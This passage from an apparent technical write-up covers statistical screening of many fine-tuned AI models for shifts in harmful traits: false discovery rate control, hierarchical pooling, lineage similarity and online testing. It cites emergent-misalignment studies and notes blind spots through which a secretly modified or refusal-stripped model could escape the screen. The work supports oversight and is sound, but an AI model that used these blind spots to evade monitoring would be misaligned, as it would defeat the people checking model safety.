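Correcting each family separately doesn't help, just as correcting each trait separately didn't. At an FDR of 10%, about 19 of the 190 unshifted families would still get a false flag.

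### Selecting families before models

The remedy is to decide which families contain a shift before deciding which models have shifted. The procedure in *Many Phenotypes* has three steps:

1. Combine the p-values in each family with Simes' test. Sort the k p-values, multiply the j-th smallest by k/j, and take the lowest result. This is a p-value for the null hypothesis that no model in the family has shifted.
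2. Run BH at 10% on the family p-values to select families.
3. Inside each selected family, run BH on the individual models at 10% times the share of families selected.

If the screener selects 10 of 200 families, the level inside each is 0.10 × 10/200 = 0.005. Here are the five smallest p-values in one such family of 25:

| Rank | p-value | p-value × 25/rank | Limit in step 3 (0.005 × rank/25) |
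|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00008 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0042 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.0056 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.0010 |

The family's p-value is 0.0020, the lowest number in the third column. With ten families selected, the cutoff for families is also 0.005, so this one passes. Step 3 then flags its first three models. Across all 200 families, the procedure selects the ten shifted ones and, on average, one unshifted family instead of 20.

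Simes' test suits this purpose because, as *The p-filter* (Barber and Ramdas, 2015) points out, a family's Simes p-value is the lowest target at which BH would flag anything in it. A selected family therefore contains at least one flagged model, provided the target in step 2 is no looser than the one in step 3. The test is valid for independent p-values and for positively dependent ones, such as those from one-sided comparisons of many derivatives with one root. Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from all members, is better at detecting a small shift that many models share, but it assumes independent tests. In a family of 25, it would count the root's sampling error 25 times.

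The reduced level in step 3 corrects for selecting the families with the most suggestive data. Benjamini and Bogomolov illustrate the bias with 100 families of two hypotheses, all of them null. An analyst selects each family whose smallest p-value is below 0.05, about one in ten, and applies Bonferroni at 5% inside it. On average, about half of the selected families then contain a false positive.

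The proof that the reduced level works resembles the one for BH. Let m be the number of families and q the target. If an unshifted family is one of k selected, the procedure tests it at level kq/m, and it has weight 1/k in the average over selected families. So its expected contribution to that average is at most q/m for any k, and the contributions of all m families add up to at most q.

The result limits the average share of false flags across selected families. No method could limit the share in every family, because any flags in an unshifted family are false. The proof requires independence between families, though Benjamini and Bogomolov also cover positive dependence among all the p-values. An error in the root's measurement affects every comparison in its family, so remeasuring the root is the easiest way to check a flagged family.

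### A lone shifted model in a quiet family

Testing families first makes it harder to find a shifted model whose relatives have not changed. If ten other families pass step 2, the model's p-value must be at most about 0.1 × 11/200/25, or 0.00022, for its family to be selected. The flat list's cutoff was 0.0044, which is 20 times higher. With 538 prompts, the power to detect an increase from 10% to 15% falls from about 45% with the flat list to about 15% when families are tested first.

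In this example, testing the flat list found more lone models only because 200 inherited flags had loosened its cutoff. If the screener had merged each family's inherited shifts into one before testing, the flat cutoff would also have been about 0.0002. The two methods would also have the same cutoff if every shifted family contained only one shifted model. Missing those lone models is harder to justify when the flags in the other families come from many separate changes, because each change is a distinct discovery, even within one family.

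*Many Phenotypes* illustrates the tradeoff with a reanalysis of real data, testing 216,130 genetic variants in a small flowering plant for links to 23 traits. Flat BH found 161 links involving 139 variants. The family-first method, with each variant as a family, found more links (174) but fewer variants (131). Flat BH had linked each of the eight dropped variants to only one trait.

A secretly modified model could well be the only one in its family that has shifted. For a trait such as help with weapons, it is therefore sensible to also test the models in a separate list that isn't grouped by family, after removing duplicates.

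### Deeper trees and overlapping groups

Testing traits within each model adds a third level below families and models. *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) introduced a procedure for trees of any depth. It runs BH on the top groups, then on the members of each group that passes, and so on down the tree, using the same target false discovery rate each time.

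Because the level never tightens, the guarantee is weak. For independent p-values, *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* gives the limit on the FDR among the most specific findings as

2 × depth × level × a constant,

where the constant is usually near 1 and never above 1.44. With three levels, each tested at 10%, the limit is at least about 60%. Guaranteeing 10% would mean testing at 1.7% or less. In the same paper's simulations, Yekutieli's procedure had an advantage when the real effects were concentrated in a few branches and lost it when they were spread out.

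Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*, instead extend the scaling of Benjamini and Bogomolov to every level. If 10 of 200 families pass, and 5 of the 25 models in one of them pass, the screener tests the traits of those five models at

0.10 × 10/200 × 5/25 = 0.001.

At each level, this method controls a weighted average, across the groups tested, of the proportion of discoveries that are false. The main version assumes the tests are positively dependent, and a stricter version allows any dependence.

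The method, called TreeBH, also lets the screener collect data for one level after seeing the results of the level above. The screener could use a quick score to select families and models, then measure all 20 traits only in the selected models.

In data on colorectal cancer and 496 types of gut bacteria, TreeBH flagged 19 types and flat BH flagged 33. TreeBH's 19 included four species that flat BH missed, two of them from a group that earlier research had linked to the disease.

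Some groups overlap instead of forming a tree. For example, a screener may want few false entries among both the families and the traits reported. Barber and Ramdas designed the p-filter for such cases. It flags a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has a small enough p-value and every group it belongs to has a small enough Simes p-value. The p-filter finds the loosest cutoffs that keep the estimated false share within target for hypotheses, families and traits at once. It assumes positive dependence among the p-values.

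They tested the p-filter on a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, which could stand for models and traits. Flat BH reported too many rows and columns with no real effects. Benjamini and Bogomolov's method, with rows as the families, controlled false rows but not false columns, while the p-filter controlled both. The p-filter never flags more results than BH does at the same target, and it needs all the p-values before it can start.

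The p-filter controls the share of false flags in the whole list, whereas Benjamini and Bogomolov's method controls the average share within selected families. Suppose 20 families each have one true and one false flag, and 20 others each have 18 true flags. Then 5% of all flags are false, but the average share within families is 25%. A screener who publishes one list of models should prefer the p-filter. If each developer receives a separate report on one family, the average within families is more relevant.

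### When the groups are wrong

All of these methods work best when shifts cluster within the groups. *Incorporating Phylogenetic Information in Microbiome Differential Abundance Studies Has No Effect* (Bichat, Plassais and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption for bacteria, where evolutionary trees seemed a natural way to form groups. Among 97 types of bacteria from food, Yekutieli's procedure found 28 that differed between foods when it used the evolutionary tree and 34 with a tree built from the bacteria's abundances. Flat BH found 55 at the same nominal FDR of 4%. In another data set, Yekutieli's procedure never tested one clearly differing type because its evolutionary relatives showed no difference.

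Grouping models by family is easier to justify, since a derivative starts with its parent's weights. But the owl trait passed between models through training data, and such a trait could appear in several families at once. The p-filter could handle this by also grouping models by training dataset, if developers disclosed their datasets more often. Missing parent records also split one family into several, so an inherited shift is counted several times.

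### One composite before twenty traits

Traits may also shift together. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tracked their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

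For each of seven traits, including harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking, they compared a model's activations when it was told to show the trait with its activations when it was told to do the opposite. The average difference defined a direction for that trait. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved along each direction.

A single combination of the seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation across 48 training runs. Movement along it mainly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. If behavioural traits move together in the same way, one test of a composite score could detect changes too small to show up in any single trait.

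Suppose fine-tuning raises six of the 20 traits by 1.5 standard errors each. Each would typically miss even an uncorrected 5% cutoff. If their errors are independent, a composite of those six traits is 3.7 standard errors above the reference. The weights matter because an equal average of all 20 traits is only 2.0 standard errors above it. A shift of 3.7 standard errors in a single trait would shrink to 0.8 in that average.

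Nghiem and colleagues' results also show that monitoring the composite alone can miss dangerous checkpoints. They tested monitors on 468 checkpoints fine-tuned on datasets that they had not used to build the monitors. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if an AI judge rated more than 6% of its answers as misaligned, which applied to 217 of them. A monitor that used only the composite missed 41 of these (18.9%), while one that used all seven traits missed four (1.8%). Two Llama runs had almost the same composite score, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

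Harmless training can also move the activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the safe advice moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice, but misaligned answers stayed below 0.5%.

This evidence comes from activations, which outsiders can measure only if they have the weights. The 468 checkpoints also came from only 36 training runs. Nobody has shown that 20 behavioural traits, measured from the models' answers, are as concentrated.

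It therefore seems unwise to make every model pass a composite test before measuring its single traits. A safer design adds the composite to the 20 traits as a twenty-first hypothesis and combines all 21 with Simes' test. A model can then pass because of either a broad shift or a large change in one trait. The correction is only slightly stricter, since the smallest p-value is multiplied by 21 instead of 20. The screener should set the composite's weights using earlier data and score all traits so that higher means worse. Positive weights then make it more plausible that the composite and the single traits are positively dependent, as Simes' test requires.

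## Hierarchical models that pool evidence across model families

The family-first procedures set how strictly each model is tested, but each model's p-value still comes only from its own answers. A hierarchical model uses *partial pooling*, which estimates each model's shift as a compromise between its own data and the data from related models. If 24 derivatives of a base model show no shift and the 25th shows a rise of 5 points, part of that rise is probably luck, so the hierarchical estimate for the 25th is below 5.

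### The weight on a model's own data

Suppose the true shifts in a family vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and the screener observes a shift y in one model, with standard error σ. The family average and the observation are two pieces of evidence about that model's true shift. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate weights each piece by one over its variance:

estimate = (y/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

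Multiplying the top and bottom by σ²τ² gives a simpler form:

estimate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The weight w on the model's own data is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance.

Suppose a model has an observed shift of 5 points with a standard error of 2, in a family whose average shift is zero. If true shifts in the family typically differ from that average by 1 point, the weight w on the observed shift is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the estimate is 1.0 point. If they typically differ by 3 points, w is 9/13 and the estimate is about 3.5 points. Using four times as many prompts would halve the standard error, which in the first case raises w to 0.5 and the estimate to 2.5 points.

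The screener has to estimate τ from the same data. Observed shifts vary more than true ones, with variance τ² + σ², so the screener can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the observed variance. If the observed shifts in a family have a standard deviation of 3.6 and the standard error is 2, the estimate of τ² is about 13 − 4 = 9. This method is unreliable in small families. With 25 models and a true τ of 1 point, it gives zero or less about a quarter of the time. The usual practice is then to set τ to zero, so that every model's estimated shift is the family average, whatever its own answers were. A fully Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging over the plausible values of τ, and it can also use information about τ from other families.

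### Four levels

A full model of the screen has levels for family, model, trait and prompt. Each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so the usual choice is to model the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the behaviour. For one model's answer to one prompt about one trait,

log odds = R + F + M + P.

- R is the root model's log odds on that prompt.
- F is the average shift of the root's derivatives on that trait.
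- M is the model's own departure from the family average on that trait.
- P is the model's peculiar reaction to that prompt.

F, M and P each follow a distribution centred on zero, and the software estimates the spread of each from all the data at once. The model's trait shift is F + M.

M needs a separate value for each trait, because one overall score per model would hide too much. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a hierarchical model to the scores of seven language models on tests in more than 60 languages. On reasoning tests, particular combinations of model and test accounted for 46.3% of the variance, more than overall differences between models did. The tests measured ability, and the variance in behavioural traits may divide differently.

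### How much families differ

Pooling by family helps only if fine-tuned models in the same family have similar behaviour, not just similar metadata. The best evidence comes from *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, using four methods that need little compute and leave the original weights unchanged. They then gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests, and an AI judge marked the answers as safe or unsafe.

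Across 235 fine-tuned models, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The results differed greatly by base model, and only the derivatives of Google's Gemma became significantly less safe on average. The changes had a standard deviation of 5.8 points among derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 14.8 among those of Mistral. Sampling noise explains little of the Mistral figure, since the difference between two scores near 55% has a standard error of about 4 points when each score is based on 330 requests.

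A derivative 15 points less safe than its family's average would therefore be ordinary among these Mistral models but more than 2.5 standard deviations away among the Qwen models, so each family needs its own τ as well as its own average.

The spread of safety changes also depended on the fine-tuning method. The standard deviation was 3.1 points for IA³, which learns a few scaling factors inside the network, and 10.9 for P-Tuning, which adds learned text-like inputs before the prompt. Taraghi and colleagues used the four methods about equally often, but they found that 96% of almost 50,000 Hugging Face models with a readable adapter configuration used LoRA. The spreads in their study probably overstate those in real families, so a screener should make a new estimate of τ.

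### HiBayES and NIST's mixed models

HiBayES, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the most developed software of this kind for AI evaluation. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues introduce it in *HiBayES* (2025) with three analyses of test results.

The first estimated one model's score on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and the overall estimate was about 66%, midway between them. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. Averaging the two subject scores would have corrected for this imbalance without a hierarchical model.

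Luettgau and colleagues also say their intervals protect against overconfidence because they are wider than the usual error bars, but those bars show a single standard error, which is always narrower than a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from about 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%. Pooling changed very little because each subject had more than a thousand answers.

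The second analysis compared two models on four tests. The hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests found the same two differences.

The third is the most useful for screening. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, usually ten times each. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A standard binomial model, which assumes one success rate for all attempts of the same kind, fits such data badly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the rate vary from task to task, fitted much better. Harmful requests may well follow the same pattern, with a model always refusing some prompts and always answering others.

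A screener shouldn't copy the priors (the assumptions about plausible values made before seeing the data) from the two-model comparison. The prior there puts 95% of its probability on a spread between models of less than 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but a rise from 10% to 15% is a change of 0.46. Thousands of answers can outweigh such a prior, but a few dozen per trait might not.

NIST, the American standards agency, has endorsed the same class of methods. Its *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of AI 800-3, describes generalized linear mixed models, which are hierarchical models for data such as right-or-wrong answers. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and distinguished a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second.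 For the wider population, mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals, provided their extra assumptions held.

The mixed models also estimate how much of the noise comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. In NIST's example, a group of AI models scored about 83% on each of two sets of tasks. On the first set, the models answered each question consistently but did better on some questions than on others. On the second, they answered each question less consistently, but their scores varied less between questions. A screener who sees the first pattern has reason to add more prompts, and one who sees the second has reason to repeat the same prompts.

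### Lineage as a tree

The four-level model treats all members of a family as equally related, but a model has more in common with its parent than with a distant cousin. A tree can represent this. Suppose each fine-tuning step adds a random change with variance s² to whatever shift the model inherits. A model's total shift is then the sum of the changes on its path from the root, and the covariance between two models' shifts is

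s² × the number of steps their paths share.

Two siblings whose parent is one step from the root share one of their two steps, so their shifts have a correlation of 0.5. Models on separate branches share no steps, so their shifts are uncorrelated.

The model from the earlier example has an observed shift of 5 points and a standard error of 2. If s is 1 point and the screener has measured its parent thoroughly enough to know the parent's shift, the estimate for the model is 1.0 point when the parent's shift is zero and 5.0 points when the parent's shift is 5.

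The tree needs a few adjustments for AI models. A merged model inherits a weighted average of its parents' shifts. s² should probably be smaller for quantization than for fine-tuning. Inherited shifts can also fade. The owl trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation, which the hierarchical model can represent by multiplying the inherited shift by 0.9 at each step. However, that trait spread through training data, so a tree based on model weights would put it on the wrong branches.

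Where lineage records are missing, the screener can estimate relatedness from outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They gave each model 128 fragments of text, 32 times each, and recorded the first four characters of every continuation. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²),

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each model's continuations that begin with a particular four characters, and the sums cover all fragments and all beginnings. S is 1 if the models continue every fragment with the same frequencies and 0 if their continuations never overlap. The distance between them is −log S.

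Yax and colleagues used these distances to correctly reconstruct the known family tree of five Mistral derivatives. With fragments of computer code instead of mathematics, the method found the right branches but misplaced the root. Across 111 openly available models, it mostly grouped models with their own families. The distances also predicted about half of the variance in scores on six standard benchmarks, even for families that were not in the prediction model's training data.

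The algorithm that draws the tree assumes, as in biology, that all ancestors are extinct, so it puts a base model that still exists at the tip of a branch beside its own derivatives. A screener can skip the tree and use the similarities directly by setting the covariance of two models' shifts to τ² × S, where S is the models' similarity. These covariances are always valid because S is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Measuring the similarities among 5,000 models would take about 20 million short queries, at 4,096 per model.

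Nobody has yet shown that PhyloLM distance predicts trait shifts, and one comparison gives reason for doubt. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) ran PhyloLM on 30 models and checked whether closer pairs gave the same wrong answers more often. The correlation was about 0.02 after they controlled for ability, and slightly stronger, at −0.09, after they also removed each model's general tendency to share errors. PhyloLM distances from two sets of prompts agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.60. Their own measure, based on how well two models' responses compress together, did better.

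Tieman and Markou could reach the models only through chat services, which wrap every prompt in extra text. Yax and colleagues had already warned that this distorts the distances. Downloading the weights avoids this problem. A more serious problem is that small edits can leave the distance near zero. A model whose maker has edited out its refusals might continue a mathematical text exactly as its root does. The pooled analysis would then treat the two as near-copies and attribute most of the observed shift to noise.

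### Three kinds of unusual model

Even with a good hierarchical model, the screener has to decide which estimates deserve a flag. Statisticians met this problem when they compared death rates between hospitals. Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model* (2011), distinguish three meanings of "unusual":

- **Different from the common average.** This test assumes that all hospitals have the same true rate, and divides y − μ by σ.
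- **An outlier.** The test allows for normal variation between hospitals, and divides y − μ by √(σ² + τ²).
- **An extreme.** The hospital may fit the normal range, but its true rate probably lies above a chosen threshold.

The table below shows the results of applying all three to the same observation, a shift of 5 points with a standard error of 2, in three imaginary model families. The threshold for an extreme is the 3-point margin.

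| Family | Average shift (μ) | Typical difference (τ) | p-value, common average | p-value, outlier | Probability that the true shift exceeds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 1% |
| Varied | 0 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 61% |
| Shifted | 4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 91% |

In the shifted family, neither of the first two tests flags the model, because its relatives have all shifted too. Yet it is the most likely to have a trait shift. In the varied family, a 5-point rise is not unusual, but the model is still more likely than not to exceed the margin. Since a trait shift has to exceed the margin, the third meaning is the right one for the main screen. The outlier test is better for finding a model that someone has tampered with, since it detects derivatives that differ from the rest of their family.

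Jones and Spiegelhalter warn against using the average as the threshold for an extreme, as several medical studies had done. About half of all hospitals are above average, and with enough data, a test will find nearly all of those significantly above average. In their data on a bowel infection in 163 English hospital trusts, true rates varied so much that this rule flagged almost the same trusts as a test that ignored normal variation between trusts. A screener can make the same mistake by using the standard errors that some programs print by default, which are meant for comparing a unit with the average and not for finding outliers.

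Detecting outliers also requires a robust estimate of τ. In a family of 25 models where the others shift little, one model with an observed shift of 20 points raises the standard deviation of the family's observed shifts from about 2.2 to 4.6, which cuts that model's z-score from 9 to 4. Jones and Spiegelhalter recommend moving the most extreme values closer to the rest before estimating τ, but using the original values to test the models.

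### Does pooling replace correction?

Some statisticians argue that a hierarchical model makes the corrections of the previous sections unnecessary. The best-known case is that of Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. They doubt that any true effect is ever exactly zero, so false rejections of that hypothesis don't concern them much. They worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. Corrections such as Bonferroni leave the estimates alone and widen the intervals, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates together. For a comparison of two members of a group, pooling multiplies the ordinary z-score by

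1 / √(1 + σ²/τ²).

This factor is always below 1, and it approaches zero when the members hardly differ, which is when false alarms are the main danger.

Their simulation is modeled on a study of coaching for a school test at eight schools. True effects varied between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ran from 9 to 18. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 repetitions, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found a significant difference in 5% of repetitions, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign.

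Those results are impressive for an analysis with no explicit correction. But they show how the method performs when the prior fits, because Gelman and colleagues drew the true effects from a normal distribution and their hierarchical model assumes one. A post on Gelman's blog, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), states that the calculation assumes the prior and the data model are both correct.

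The running example, where only 1% of hypotheses are real shifts, badly violates the condition. A normal distribution with the same variance as the true shifts has a τ of about 0.5 points, so with a standard error of 2 points, w is about 0.06. A model with an observed shift of 10 points, five standard errors from zero, gets an estimate of 0.6 points. The analysis produces almost no false flags, but it also misses almost all of the 1,000 real shifts. Gelman and colleagues concede that FDR methods may make sense in fields like genetics, where a few real effects lie among a vast number of zeros, and a screen for rare trait shifts is much closer to that case than to the eight schools example.

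Pooling also assumes that the members of a family are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the answers, the screener has no reason to expect a larger shift from one than from another. Known differences, such as the fine-tuning method, belong in the model as predictors. If the screener doesn't know about a difference, pooling can attribute the family's shift to a member that doesn't share it. In the shifted family above, a model with an observed shift of exactly zero gets an estimate of 3.2 points and a 59% chance of exceeding the margin. If its developer had repaired its refusals, the pooled analysis would penalise the only developer who had fixed the problem. A model should go on a public list only if its own answers show a shift.

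A third condition is that the analysis includes every comparison. Gelman (2017) advises against picking out a few comparisons and then adjusting their p-values. A screener who fits the hierarchical model only to AI models that look suspicious will overestimate τ and pool too little. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes a remark that, ironically, Gelman now spends "lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons".

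Researchers still cite the original paper as a reason to skip correction. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret broad scientific statements, does so for its multilevel analysis. Luettgau and colleagues likewise state that HiBayES needs no adjustment, and UK AISI's summary, *HiBayES*, promotes this as an advantage when comparing many models. None of the three analyses by Luettgau and colleagues tests this claim, because nobody knows the true differences in real evaluation data and so can't count the false alarms. Jones and Spiegelhalter argue more convincingly that someone who only describes the rates can ignore multiple testing, but anyone who names particular hospitals as unusual has to account for it.

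### Priors that leave room for outliers

The worst failure, missing rare extreme models, happens mainly because the normal distribution has thin tails. In a family with a τ of 1 point, a normal prior makes a true shift of 10 points practically impossible, so the analysis attributes most of an observed 10-point shift to noise. Jones and Spiegelhalter suggest replacing the normal distribution with a *t* distribution, which has heavier tails, or with a mixture of normal distributions.

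The table compares a normal prior with a *t* prior that has three degrees of freedom. Both are centred on zero with a scale of 1 point, and the standard error is again 2 points.

| Observed shift | Estimate, normal | Estimate, *t* | Chance of exceeding 3 points, normal | Chance of exceeding 3 points, *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1% | 22% |
| 10 points | 2.0 | 7.9 | 13% | 98% |

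Under the normal prior, the model with the 10-point shift would not appear on any reasonable list of flagged models. Under the *t* prior, its estimate retains most of the shift, while the 5-point observation still shrinks by more than half because noise could more easily explain it.

A mixture prior expresses the screener's beliefs more directly, for example that 99% of models have a shift near zero and 1% have a substantial one. With the running example's true mixture, an observed shift of 5 points has a 19% chance of being real, and one of 8 points has a 91% chance. The local FDR gives the same probabilities. The mixture is the better choice when most fine-tuning does nothing to a trait and a few models change a lot, and the *t* distribution is better when shifts come in all sizes. HiBayES can help to choose between them because it scores how well each fitted statistical model would predict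 new data.

### From probabilities to a flag list

There is a simple procedure for building a flag list from a hierarchical model, although Ogle (2019), writing for ecologists, noted that hierarchical Bayesian analysis lacks a clear procedure for multiple comparisons. For each hypothesis, the screener calculates the probability of no shift (a true shift within the margin), then sorts the hypotheses from the lowest probability to the highest. The average of these probabilities over any list is the expected share of false flags on it, often called the *Bayesian FDR*. The screener adds hypotheses in order for as long as the average stays at or below the target.

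| Rank | Probability of no shift | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 12% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 40% | 14.5% |

With a target of 10%, the list stops after five. Correlation between the tests doesn't affect the calculation, because the expected number of false flags is always the sum of the individual probabilities. But correlation does make the actual share of false flags less predictable, as it does with BH.

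If all hypotheses have the same prior, this gives almost the same list as BH. A hierarchical model does better when it can learn which families have more shifts. Suppose the 5,000 models form 200 families of 25, and 20 of those families contain 910 of the 1,000 real shifts. A hierarchical model that has learned this pattern would find about 430 real shifts with 48 false flags, more than three times as many real shifts as BH would find with the same share of false flags. It would require much less evidence to flag a model in the 20 active families and much more in the other 180. As a result, it would find only two or three of the 90 real shifts in those 180 families, while BH would find about 11. The most dangerous traits therefore need a separate list, as they do with family-first testing.

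The stated false share is reliable only if the prior is accurate. If the fitted model puts the share of real shifts at 1% and the true share is 0.5%, a list with an expected false share of 10% is about 18% false. BH would tighten its cutoff automatically. Bayesian monitors that track a model over time have a similar weakness. The screener can partly check the prior by running the repeat measurements of unchanged models through the same analysis and counting how many it flags, but this won't show whether the assumed share of real shifts is right.

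Weighted BH can use family information without relying on the prior for its error guarantee. The screener fits the hierarchical model to one sweep, turns its probabilities into weights with a floor and a cap, and applies weighted BH to fresh answers from the next sweep. If the prior is bad, the screen loses some power, but the FDR stays at its target as long as the new p-values are valid. The floor prevents a lone tampered model in a family with no other apparent shifts from getting a weight close to zero.

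## Testing each new upload once, as it arrives

All the procedures so far start from a finished list of hypotheses. A website that labels or blocks harmful models before anyone downloads them never has one. Hugging Face grows by about 2,500 models a day, and the site must decide on each upload before it has results for the next. BH does not work here because it needs all the p-values at once.

If a screener reran BH every evening on everything tested so far, old verdicts would keep changing because of other people's models, and developers would have reason to complain. Suppose the ten p-values from the BH example belong to ten models uploaded on Monday. BH at 10% flags the three with 0.002, 0.024 and 0.028. On Tuesday ten more models arrive, none with a p-value below 0.2. The limits for the first three ranks halve to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015, so the models with 0.024 and 0.028 lose their flags.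 If six of Tuesday's models had p-values near zero instead, all three of Monday's flags would stay, and Monday's model with 0.046 would be flagged too.

Below, each upload has one hypothesis, either that a single trait has shifted or, with Simes' test, that at least one of the 20 traits has.

### Online control and LOND

An *online* procedure sets the cutoff for each upload using only the results of earlier uploads, and keeps the list's FDR within its target after every upload. In the basic version, each decision is final. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) uses a stricter standard, which limits the expected value of the highest false share the list ever reaches. This protects readers when the screener chooses when to publish the list.

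The simplest online rule is alpha-spending. The screener divides the allowed error rate, here 10%, among an endless sequence of uploads and uses each upload's share as its p-value cutoff. This controls even the FWER, but it detects almost no shifts once the shares become small.

*On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* introduced LOND, short for "levels based on number of discoveries". It multiplies each share by one plus the number of flags so far:

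cutoff for upload i = α × γᵢ × (1 + flags so far),

where α is the target FDR and the shares γᵢ, fixed in advance, add up to 1.

For independent tests, the proof that this works resembles the one for BH. If upload i is a false flag, the list has at least 1 + (earlier flags) entries, so this flag adds at most 1/(1 + earlier flags) to the false share. The probability that an unshifted upload gets flagged is at most its cutoff. Multiplying these two bounds gives α × γᵢ, and these contributions add up to at most α.

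Suppose the shares fall as one over the square of the arrival order. To add up to 1, they have to be about 0.61/i². With a 10% target and no earlier flags, the cutoff for the 1,000th upload is

0.1 × 0.61/1,000² ≈ 0.00000006,

or 6 in 100 million. After 20 flags it is 21 times as high, about 1.3 in a million. Both are very strict. A rise from 10% to 15%, measured with 538 prompts on each side, would pass the first cutoff 0.3% of the time and the second 1.3% of the time.

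Shares that fall more slowly help later uploads at the expense of the first few. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, suggest

γᵢ = 0.0722 × log(i) / (i × e^√log(i)),

with log 2 in place of log 1 in the numerator for the first upload. The 1,000th upload then has a cutoff of 3.6 in a million with no earlier flags, about 60 times looser. If the screener can put a firm limit on the number of uploads, equal shares are another option. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, a review of the field, report that versions with such a limit are always more powerful than the unlimited ones.

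### Earning budget back

Foster and Stine's *alpha-investing* (2008), the first method of this kind, treats the error budget as money. Testing an upload at a small cutoff c reduces the budget by slightly more than c, unless the upload is flagged, in which case nothing is deducted and the budget grows by α. With a 10% target and a cutoff of 0.00014, which is where BH settled in the running example, each flag adds enough to the budget for about 700 more tests. BH flagged about one hypothesis in 700 at that cutoff, so the additions would just offset the deductions.

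Alpha-investing controls only the ratio of the expected number of false flags to the expected number of flags, which can be much lower than the FDR. If a screen gives 100 true flags in 90% of runs and a single false flag in the other 10%, its FDR is 10% but this ratio is about 0.1%.

LORD ("levels based on recent discovery") controls the FDR itself when the tests are independent. In the improved version by Ramdas and colleagues, often called LORD++, the screener starts with half the budget and spreads it over future uploads according to the shares. The first flag adds the other half, and every later flag adds the full α. The screener spreads each addition in the same way, starting from the upload after the flag. An upload's cutoff is the sum of the amounts assigned to it. These rules keep the total of all cutoffs so far, which is an estimate of the number of false flags, below α times the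 number of flags.

With a 10% target and the slower shares above, each flag after the first adds the following to later cutoffs:

| Uploads since the flag | Added to the cutoff, per million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 365 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 75,000 (about a month) | 0.04 |

A model with a p-value of 0.004 gets flagged if it arrives right after another flag, but probably not if it arrives an hour later. Robertson and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in clinical trials, where a drug company may object if its drug faces a stricter test than its competitors' drugs did. A screener who publishes flags should therefore publish the p-values too.

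LORD also starts slowly. With 1% of uploads shifted and 538 prompts on each side, it has about a 60% chance of flagging none of the first day's 2,500 uploads, about 25 of which have shifted. BH, applied at the end of the day, would flag about three. With 2,150 prompts on each side, LORD would usually make its first flag within a few hundred uploads and then flag uploads regularly, with each flag loosening the thresholds for later tests.

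### SAFFRON and ADDIS

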